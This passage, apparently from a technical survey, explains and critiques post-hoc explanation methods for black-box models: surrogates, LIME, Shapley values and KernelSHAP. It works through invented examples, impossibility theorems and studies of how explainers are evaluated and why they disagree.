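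These forests are also much smaller than normal ones. Finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a forest. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version guarantees an exact match, but its trees had about 20% more leaves. For most surrogates, researchers do not attempt such a guarantee. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the common methods require agreement with the black box only on a finite set of inputs.

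Rudin's premise is therefore best read as a claim about black boxes with complicated behaviour, not just a complicated form. Any copy of such a model that is short enough to read will be wrong in some cases. But a user who can query the black box can do more about this than Rudin's argument suggests. They can run both models on the case at hand and discard the explanation if the outputs differ, which identifies the 10% of cases where the models disagree.

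If a bank's model approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but explains none of its decisions. An agreement figure therefore means little unless it is compared with what a surrogate would score by always predicting the most common outcome. A surrogate can also reach the same decision as the model for a different reason, so even with 90% agreement, far more than 10% of its explanations can be wrong.

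The last step of Rudin's argument, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, is weaker. The black box may still predict well on new cases even when the surrogate copies it poorly, but the user then lacks a reliable account of how it makes those predictions.

### ProPublica's copy of COMPAS

Rudin thinks the more important problem is that people confuse matching a model's outputs with matching its computations. Her main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score used by American courts. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race as well as on age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

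A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a secret score gives 6 points to anyone under 25 and 0 to everyone else. An outsider has the scores of twelve people:

| Age | Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The best linear surrogate using age and group subtracts about 2.8 points for every ten years of age and adds about 0.8 points for group B, even though the score never uses the group. A straight line cannot follow the sudden drop after age 20, so it puts the 20-year-olds too low and the 30-year-olds too high. Since most of the 20-year-olds are in group B and most of the 30-year-olds are not, a weight on the group corrects part of the error. If the outsider replaced age with a yes-or-no feature for being under 25, the surrogate would fit perfectly and the weight on the group would be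 zero.

Controlling for age in a linear model is therefore not enough to show that a score uses race. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS ignores race, but she does not show that it does. An outsider able to query COMPAS could test whether it uses race directly by changing only a defendant's recorded race. If no tested defendant's score changed, the surrogate's weight on race would be poor evidence of direct use. The test would not settle whether the score is fair, because a score can disadvantage a group through criminal history alone.

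Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The surrogate in the invented example would then be acceptable as a rough description of who gets high scores, but not as grounds for telling a member of group B that their group was a reason for their score.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc explainers by comparing them to idealized scientific models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, which is false of every real gas, but students still learn something true about pressure and temperature from it. Critics point out that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and does not always match it. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that a surrogate can still give real understanding, because both are also true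 of idealized scientific models.

Fleisher names three signs that a false statement in a model is a useful idealization and not a mistake. It may make the model simple enough to understand. It may mark some factors as making no important difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions to zero. Or it may remove factors that do matter in order to isolate one pattern. For example, a biological model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

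Fleisher's main example is LIME, which fits a simple surrogate around one prediction, but the argument also applies to global surrogates. The argument concerns what is possible in principle. Fleisher concedes that a mistake can also make a model simpler, that the signs are not conclusive, and that successful uses of explainers may be rare so far.

Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and can calculate how little the omitted interactions matter elsewhere. Most surrogates lack this advantage. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, therefore asks for evidence that an explainer distorts only what makes no difference. Sullivan's counterexample is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which emissions from roads spread only 5 km and those from farms much further. The shortcut saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later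 removed it.

Sullivan considers several possible tests. One requires the explainer to match the black box's output for every input. Another checks whether the black box reaches the same decision without the features that the explainer treats as irrelevant. Either test can be relaxed to require success only with some minimum probability, though Sullivan doubts that even 80% would be enough to establish what caused a decision. Users must also be told that the explanation is an idealization and what it is for.

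The bank's surrogate fails the second test because every extra thousand euros of debt lowers the real score by a point. The pruned born-again trees are much closer to a good idealization. They differ from the forest only where there are no training records, and a user can look up which branches were cut.

Whether a distortion is acceptable also depends on the purpose. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Annexe 3* that surrogates are good for diagnosing and improving models and can help expose overfitting and bias. It warns that they often miss some of a model's nonlinear behaviour and interactions, since a copy simple enough to understand may be too simple to represent the original. It recommends using R² to measure how well the surrogate approximates the model.

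An engineer looking for faults can use even a rough surrogate in this way, because they can check each suspicion it raises by querying the black box. But a high R² is not enough to show that a surrogate can explain a refusal to an applicant. The bank's surrogate has an R² of 0.993, yet an applicant refused because of debts would hear only about income.

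## Explaining one prediction with LIME and Shapley values

A local surrogate only has to match the black box near one input, rather than for every kind of input as a global surrogate does, so a much simpler model may be enough. For example, the bank's model is income²/100 − debts, and applicant C earns 40 and owes 6. For incomes close to 40, income²/100 is almost the same as 0.8 × income − 16, so the whole model is close to 0.8 × income − debts − 16. That formula is short enough to read, and unlike the global surrogate, it includes the debts.

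LIME fits a local surrogate of this kind. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Each produces a feature attribution, which assigns every feature a number said to be its share in the prediction. Both can work with query access alone.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain how a model classified an email, it takes these steps:

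1. Describe the email by the words it contains, whatever features the model itself uses.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, using at most K words. Its weights are the explanation.

For a photograph, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and LIME greys some of them out. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimizes

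L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

In this formula, f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists the words or patches left in that copy. D measures distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The complexity penalty Ω is zero here for up to K words and infinite for more. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a quick approximate method and then fits their weights. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

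Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. They then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. The test posts had the same headers, so the model's reliance on them did not lower its measured accuracy.

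They also named two limits. First, some behaviour can't be described in terms of words or patches. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible. Second, if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

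### How wide a neighbourhood

The example function equals 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ when x₃ is at least 0, and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ otherwise. Suppose LIME explains its output at (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the weighted copies form a bell curve around that point in each feature. The slope for x₂ is then 5 times the share of the weight where x₃ is at least 0, minus 5 times the rest:

| Spread of the copies (standard deviation) | Weight where x₃ is at least 0 | Slope for x₂ | R² of the surrogate |
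|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 1.9 | 0.22 |

A tight neighbourhood gives the right slope, +5 here and −5 at a point where x₃ is −0.5. With a spread of 0.6, the slope is 3, which is wrong for every input. The surrogate also gives x₃ a slope of about 2.3, although a small change in x₃ does not affect the prediction at this point. A user who checked the R² of 0.40 would at least see that the surrogate fits poorly.

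But a neighbourhood can be too tight. A random forest gives the same prediction throughout each of its regions, so if all the copies fell in one region, every numerical feature would get a slope of zero.

LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is wide. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software divides each feature at its quartiles into four bins. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a random value within that bin. The surrogate uses only whether each value is in the same bin as the original, and a copy's distance from the original depends on how many values are in a different bin. The default kernel width is ¾ of the square root of the number of features. With that width, a copy with every value in a different bin still has 41% of the weight of a copy with every value in the same bin. *Beyond Linear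 Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) concludes that the default cannot be regarded as truly local.

At (0.1, 0.6, 0.6) in the example function, LIME with these settings gives "x₂ is above 0.5" a weight of about 0.4. With x₃ held at 0.6, moving x₂ into that bin from elsewhere in its range raises the output by 5 on average. LIME's figure is much lower because almost half of its weighted sample consists of copies where x₃ is negative and the effect is reversed.

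With enough copies, the explanation depends only on which bins the record is in. If one income bin runs from €40,000 to €60,000 and a credit model changes its behaviour at €45,000, applicants earning €42,000 and €58,000 will get the same weight for income if their other features also share bins. An applicant whose income rises from €39,900 to €40,100 may get a quite different explanation. LIME also chooses the bin for each feature independently, so when features are correlated, the model has to extrapolate for many of the copies.

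Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives no weight to features the model never uses, and that for a linear model each weight is proportional to the true one. But the proportion can differ from feature to feature. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they applied a slightly simplified LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. At a kernel width of 1, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1 instead of 10 and −10. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero. The bins cause this distortion. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without them, LIME recovers a linear model's weights given enough copies.

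### Random copies and closer fits

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same record can give different explanations. More copies make the explanations more stable, but a narrow neighbourhood needs far more of them because most get almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) proves how many copies are enough for yes-or-no features. Each additional feature multiplies that number by at least 16, and halving the neighbourhood's width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. This number is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME often stabilises with far fewer copies.

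In recent tests of LIME, poor fit was a bigger problem than randomness, so getting the same explanation on every run was not a sign of accuracy. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network's predictions on eight datasets and compared the weights from repeated runs. Ordinary linear LIME scored at least 0.98 on every dataset, where 1 means the weights always had the same proportions. Yet the R² of its surrogates was below 0.56 on six of the eight datasets, and only 0.24 on images of handwritten digits.

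Their alternative surrogate is a decision tree with soft splits, so its output changes gradually from one branch to the next. On California house prices, it raised R² from 0.30 to 0.96. On the digits, it reached an R² of 0.58, but the repeatability score fell from 0.98 to 0.82. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate fitted better, with an R² of 0.87 against the soft tree's 0.71.

Shrestha and colleagues changed both the copies and the surrogate. They compared ordinary LIME with LEMON and their own method, HF-LIME, on five datasets, with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. LEMON still fits a linear surrogate but draws all its copies from a ball around the record. HF-LIME uses the same kind of ball, but its surrogate is built from straight pieces and can capture bends and interactions between features. On average, LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's, and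 HF-LIME's was 65% lower.

Their figures for a neural network trained on wine data show how inaccurate LIME can be at its default width. Its typical error in the predicted probability was 0.06 at a width of 0.1 and 0.50 at the default. Always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.50. HF-LIME's error at the default width was 0.20. The comparison favours the newer methods somewhat, because the test inputs came from the same ball as those methods' training copies. A surrogate with bends and interactions is also harder to read than a short list of weights. For the example function, though, a surrogate that allowed x₂ to interact with the sign of x₃ could be right at every width.

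### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the rule as the basis of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

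Imagine revealing a record's M features one at a time in a random order. After each step, v(S) is the expected prediction given the set S of features revealed so far. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature is revealed, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

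The formula leaves open what to do about the features not yet revealed. The marginal version takes their values from the data as a whole, whatever is already known. The conditional version takes them only from records that match what is known:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, C)], where x_S stands for the record's known values and C for the other features of a randomly chosen record
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

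The choice can reverse a feature's sign. For applicant C, the bank's three records give these values:

| Known about applicant C | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Income is 40 | 13 | 10 |
| Debts are 6 | 3.67 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the marginal version, learning the income adds 6.33 and learning the debts subtracts 3, whichever comes first, so their Shapley values are 6.33 and −3. In the conditional version, whichever fact comes first adds 3.33 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.67. The model subtracts debts, but they now count in the applicant's favour because the only person in the data who owes 6 also earns the most.

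If the bank's model ignored debts completely, the conditional version would still give them half the credit, while the marginal version would give them none. The marginal version is therefore better for finding out what the model does, but it shares partial dependence's weakness of extrapolation. When only one feature is known, the marginal v is that feature's partial dependence, so the 13 in the table is the height of the earlier PD curve at an income of 40.

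Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but to calculate it they assumed that features are independent, which amounts to using the marginal version. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, still uses the marginal version by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Analysts who want the conditional version can use other software, such as the package described in *shapr* (2025).

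Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions plus the average prediction must equal the prediction. A missing feature must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Although this theorem is often given as a reason to prefer SHAP, it takes v as given. The marginal and conditional values for applicant C both have the three properties, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

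### Getting Shapley values from a linear fit

With 30 features there are about 1.07 billion sets S, too many to evaluate one by one for each prediction. KernelSHAP avoids this by turning the calculation into a weighted linear fit, much like LIME's:

1. Pick a set of features to count as known.
2. Estimate v for that set by filling in the other features from a sample of records and averaging the predictions.
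3. Repeat for many sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts v from which features are known, giving a set of k features the weight (M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)].

"M choose k" is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the values of those two exactly, and the attributions add up to the difference between them. Sets with one feature known or one missing get the largest finite weights because they show most directly what a single feature does. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

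Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all the sets gives the exact Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that this weighting formula produces the Shapley values and that other weights produce other summaries. In practice the software samples sets in proportion to their weights, so its results contain some random error, as LIME's do.

### Equal attributions, opposite effects

The marginal Shapley values for the example function are easy to work out by hand. At (0, 0.5, 0.5) the output is 2.5, and the average output is 0. Knowing only x₂ or only x₃ leaves the expected output at 0, because the PD curves of both features are flat. Knowing both raises it to 2.5, and x₁ has no effect because its value is 0. Whichever of x₂ and x₃ is revealed second therefore gets the whole 2.5. Each is second in half the orders, so the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0, 1.25 and 1.25.

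KernelSHAP gives the same answer. With three features, it weights every set of one or two equally. The best linear fit assigns 1.25 to each of x₂ and x₃, but it is off by 1.25 on four of the six sets, a sign that no additive summary describes this function well.

At (0, −0.5, −0.5) the output is again 2.5, and the same reasoning gives Shapley values of 0, 1.25 and 1.25. Raising x₂ by 0.1 increases the output to 3 at the first point but lowers it to 2 at the second. Because the Shapley values are the same at both points, a reader cannot tell from them alone whether raising x₂ would increase or lower the output. At (0, 0, 0.5) all three Shapley values are zero, although the slope in x₂ is 5, as it is at the first point.

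Even without interactions, the sign of a Shapley value doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the record's value and the average. The bank's applicant A earns only 20, which is below the applicants' average, so income gets −5.67 even though earning more would raise the score.

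Features can also get credit for predictions they had no part in. Amoukou and Brunel prove this for functions that, like their example, switch between formulas. In a simple case, a model outputs feature A when a third feature, the switch, is negative, and feature B when the switch is positive. Suppose A and B both average zero, the switch is equally likely to be positive or negative, and all three features are independent. For a record with A = 1, B = 8 and a negative switch, the output is 1 and B is never used. The Shapley values are 0.75 for A, 2 for B and −1.75 for the switch. B gets the most because the calculation includes orders in which B is revealed before the switch, when B could still affect the output. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME has a similar problem when its copies fall on both sides of a switch.

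### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these are not isolated cases. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a chosen set of baseline data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

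SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output changes as one feature moves within a certain distance of its present value, and has two possibilities in mind, such as rising and falling. The user looks at the attributions and decides. Two numbers measure how good the user's rule is. Its specificity is the probability of not answering "falling" for a rising model, in the worst case over all rising models. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" for a falling model, again in the worst case. The main theorem is that, for any rule based only on complete and linear attributions,

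specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the record and follow other straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size can meet this requirement. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the neighbourhood.

The proof uses two models that behave differently near the record but have the same attributions. Suppose the feature ranges evenly from −1 to 1, the record has the value 0, and the neighbourhood extends 0.2 to each side. Inside the neighbourhood, one model outputs x and the other outputs −x, so both output 0 at the record. Outside it, both models fall by 3.125 for each unit of distance from its edge, which makes the average output of each model −1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 0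 − (−1) = 1 in both models, although one rises with the feature near the record and the other falls. Changing the slope outside the neighbourhood could produce any other attribution.

If the data contain more features, the two models can ignore them. Linearity and completeness then force those features' attributions to zero, so they add no information. The proof does not depend on interactions between features. The attribution compares the record with the whole baseline, so it depends on the model's behavior far from the record, while the user is asking about its behavior nearby.

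Two common uses of attributions depend on questions of this kind. People use them for recourse, which means finding out what a person should change to get a better result, and to check whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival figures. The example function at (0, 0, 0.5) shows why that inference is invalid.

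### Questions the theorems leave open

The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every model in a class, so attributions could still be right for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of one-feature models with a randomly chosen parameter, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the attributions to answer both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

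The theorems do not apply to LIME, which is not complete in this sense, or to the slope itself, which reliably shows the effect of a small enough change if the model is smooth at that point. Knowing that a model is close to linear also helps a user interpret an attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider smooth models and attributions that are complete and linear and give zero to unused features. They show that each attribution equals the feature's slope times its distance from a baseline value, plus a remainder. If the attribution method is stable, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. For a nearly linear model, a user who knows the baseline can therefore usually work out the direction of the effect.

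Despite the theorems, Shapley values remain valid answers to the question that defines them. At both points in the example, the function's output is 2.5 above average, and explaining why takes both x₂ and x₃, so splitting the credit equally between them is a fair summary. A bank can use such numbers to see why a model scores one customer above the average, but they are much less useful to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

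Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness because they consider it too restrictive. They begin with models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside, give each feature credit if its value is within the box's limits, and build other models by adding boxes. One natural way of scaling the credit leads back to partial dependence, with all values of the other features weighted equally. This avoids the theorems, but partial dependence is zero everywhere for x₂ in the example function.

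### Interactions, regions and direct queries

An explainer can also report interactions separately. In the example function, x₂ alone and x₃ alone would each get 0, and the pair would get 2.5. This is more informative than giving each feature 1.25 because it shows that each feature's effect depends on the other. But the numbers are still the same at (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, −0.5), so they don't show the direction of either feature's effect.

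Regional attributions try to avoid mixing records that the model treats differently. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO trains a model without each feature in turn and measures how much worse the prediction for each record becomes. It then groups records with similar results and gives each record its group's average. In the model that switches between A and B, this can separate records where the prediction depends on A from those where it depends on B.

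R-LOCO measures how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect. In the example function, leaving out x₂ increases the error by the same amount whether x₃ is positive or negative, so R-LOCO gives no basis for separating the two cases. Herbinger and colleagues' regional PD curves would separate them, because that method groups records by the shape of their curves. R-LOCO also requires the real outcomes and several newly trained models, so its results describe what the features contribute to prediction in general as much as what one particular black box does.

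The simplest remedy is to test the specific question directly on the black box. For the two points in the example function, one extra query each shows that a small increase in x₂ raises the output at one and lowers it at the other. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula also gives a small number of queries for a single feature. If the output never changes by more than the feature does, five random queries are enough to detect, with 92% probability and no false alarms, whether moving that feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%.

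Testing feature changes directly often takes fewer model queries than computing an attribution. Drawing an applicant's ICE curves for 30 features at 20 values each takes 600 queries. LIME uses 5,000 by default, and SHAP uses 50,000 on tabular data with Bilodeau and colleagues' settings (500 sets of features, each filled in from 100 records). The curves show which single changes would turn a refusal into an approval, although the applicant may not be able to make them.

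ICE curves can miss results that require two changes at once. Trying every pair of features at 20 values each would take 174,000 queries, so it helps to know which pairs to try first. An attribution can suggest some, such as x₂ and x₃ at (0, 0.5, 0.5), and a few hundred queries can then show how the model's output changes as both features vary.

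## How to tell whether an explanation is right

Anyone can check a model's prediction once the outcome is known, for example by seeing whether a loan applicant repaid the loan. There is usually nothing to check an explanation of a black box against, because people use explainers when they don't already have a correct account of how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can be correct about the outcome or about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome from those that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the right relationship. When LIME gave weight to the header word "Posting", it was right about the newsgroup model, although the word has nothing to do with atheism.

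Researchers test explainers indirectly. They run an explainer on a model whose workings are known, compare its explanations with those of other explainers, alter the model to see whether the explanation changes, or measure whether people do better with the explanation than without it.

### Models with known answers

An analyst can test an explainer by running it on a white-box model, giving it only query access, and comparing the result with the model's actual structure. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, with a model that uses US health survey data to estimate who has had a heart attack. The model adds up curves for single features and some pairs of features, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each curve matters on average.

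One study compared each explainer's ranking of the features with the model's own using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

| Explainer | τ | Pairs of features in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
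| LIME, at its plateau | about 0.63 | 81% |

The study does not define "sample", but the term probably means one person whose prediction was explained. LIME's ten highest-ranked features had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true top ten. That score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so the lists shared about six features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that LIME misidentified roughly half of the top ten, which slightly overstates the error, since it missed about four.

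### Error or a different definition

Some of this gap is error, and some may arise because the explainers measure something else. Taking more samples helps to tell which, because it reduces random error. This seems to have narrowed the gap for KernelSHAP. LIME's gap did not shrink, so its cause was either a systematic error, such as extrapolation, or a different definition of importance.

The bank's model shows how far definitions alone can drive explainers apart. For applicant C, who earns 40 and owes 6, it computes 40²/100 − 6 = 10. Every row below is free of error:

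| Measure for applicant C | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the model's formula | 16 | −6 |
| Slope, which LIME estimates in a narrow neighbourhood | 0.8 | −1 |
| Slope times the feature's value | 32 | −6 |
| Partial dependence at the applicant's value | 13 | 3.67 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 6.33 | −3 |

Judged by slope, debts matter more than income. Every other row puts income first.

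Each Shapley value here is a term of the formula minus that term's average over the bank's three applicants. The averages are 9.67 and −3. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that marginal Shapley values recover any additive model in this way, even if its features are correlated. The heart-attack model also has interactions between features, which Shapley values include in the scores of single features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not explain how they matched the model's interacting pairs to single features, so part of KernelSHAP's remaining gap could come from the matching.

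Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tried to remove such differences before scoring the explainers. They multiplied LIME's slopes by the feature values and added the average contributions back to SHAP's scores. Where the model had an interaction, they compared totals for all the features involved. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions have the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. On four real datasets, the errors ranged from 0.000 to 0.049 for SHAP, from 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME, and from 0.278 to 0.821 for partial dependence.

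These adjustments seem to favour SHAP. They add the true averages of the model's terms back to its scores, and nobody has those averages for a black box. LIME's adjusted score for applicant C's income would be 32 instead of 16, although the slope behind it is exactly right. Partial dependence recovers the shape of both functions in the bank's model, but the constants it adds would give an error of 0.19 for applicant C unless the comparison removed them.

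On 2,000 artificial models, every explainer's error grew as the models gained features and interactions. This trend is more informative than the explainers' ranking. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer that does poorly on such models should not be expected to do well on a typical neural network, which has more interactions. For the same reason, success on a simple model is weaker evidence of how an explainer will do on a neural network.

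They also checked whether explainers that predict the model's output more accurately have more accurate attributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the dataset and model. Each correlation is based on only four or five explainers, but treating a close fit to the model's output as proof of a correct explanation would be unwise.

Another test builds a known rule into the data instead of the model, then checks whether the explainer finds the features that the rule uses. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021), SHAP scored 26% higher than LIME on average at finding these features when explaining a random forest trained on such data. SHAP's score rose with the amount of data, and so did the forest's accuracy. A low score may therefore mean that the forest never learned the rule, in which case even an explainer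 that described the forest perfectly would score badly.

In an extreme case, Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict random numbers from 20 unrelated features. The model overfitted, so it used many of the features anyway. These features were important according to SHAP, but none were important according to permutation importance on test data. Both results were correct, because SHAP measured what the model used, while permutation importance measured what helped it predict new cases.

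### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with an outcome z that is either 1 or −1 and two measurements:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = noise

If the noise is 4 and the outcome z is 1, then x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 4. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ always gives the right answer. But someone who saw only x₂ could do no better than guess, because the noise is unrelated to z. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that the lighting of the background could play this role in a photograph.

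If both features average zero, the marginal Shapley values in this case are 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂, so the uninformative feature gets almost as much credit as the informative one. Wilming and colleagues analysed a more general version and found that LIME, partial dependence, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP all credit the suppressor. Marginal plots do not, because the average prediction among records with the same x₂ is equal for every value of x₂.

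Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so they count it as a mistake when an explainer credits a feature without that association. They worry because a pathologist who sees part of an image highlighted will probably assume that it has something to do with the disease.

However, −4 correctly describes the model. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and without x₂ the model could no longer cancel the noise. Someone reading the formula x₁ − x₂ would also see a weight on x₂ as large as the one on x₁, so a white-box model can mislead in the same way. The result is strong evidence against reading attributions as a list of features related to the outcome, but not evidence that SHAP or LIME misreports what the model does.

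Wilming and colleagues' example is linear and has only two features. They note that real suppressors usually carry at least a little information about the outcome, which makes the correct score unclear.

### Comparing explainers with each other

Analysts who have no known correct explanation to check against often run several explainers and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

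The team then compared six explainers on four datasets, two of them tabular, one of news articles and one of images. For a news classifier, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words in each explanation, about a quarter of a typical text. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

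Too few samples cannot account for this. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, or used far more than earlier work recommended, and for the COMPAS data they calculated the Shapley values exactly.

Some scores of agreement between explainers are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, one score counts how many features appear in both explainers' top five, but the COMPAS dataset has only seven features. Any two top-five lists must therefore share at least three, and random lists share about 3.6 on average, so an overlap of 70% would be no better than chance.

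Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. For example, applicant A's income has a positive slope in the bank's model and a negative Shapley value. One data scientist nevertheless concluded that only the first of two predictions could be trusted, because a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in the first explanation and against it in the second. *GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to the ways explainers handle interactions and correlated features.

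Later applied studies have found almost every level of agreement:

- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features. The average was 4 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression.
- In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which classifies gaze from electrical signals around the eyes, the rank correlation was 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. The study compared LIME's explanations of selected cases with SHAP's overall ranking, so some of the difference may be between those cases and the average.
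- In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two methods was 0.11.

None of these studies repeats Krishna and colleagues' design, and they use different models, features and scores. They confirm that disagreement is common but don't establish how often it occurs.

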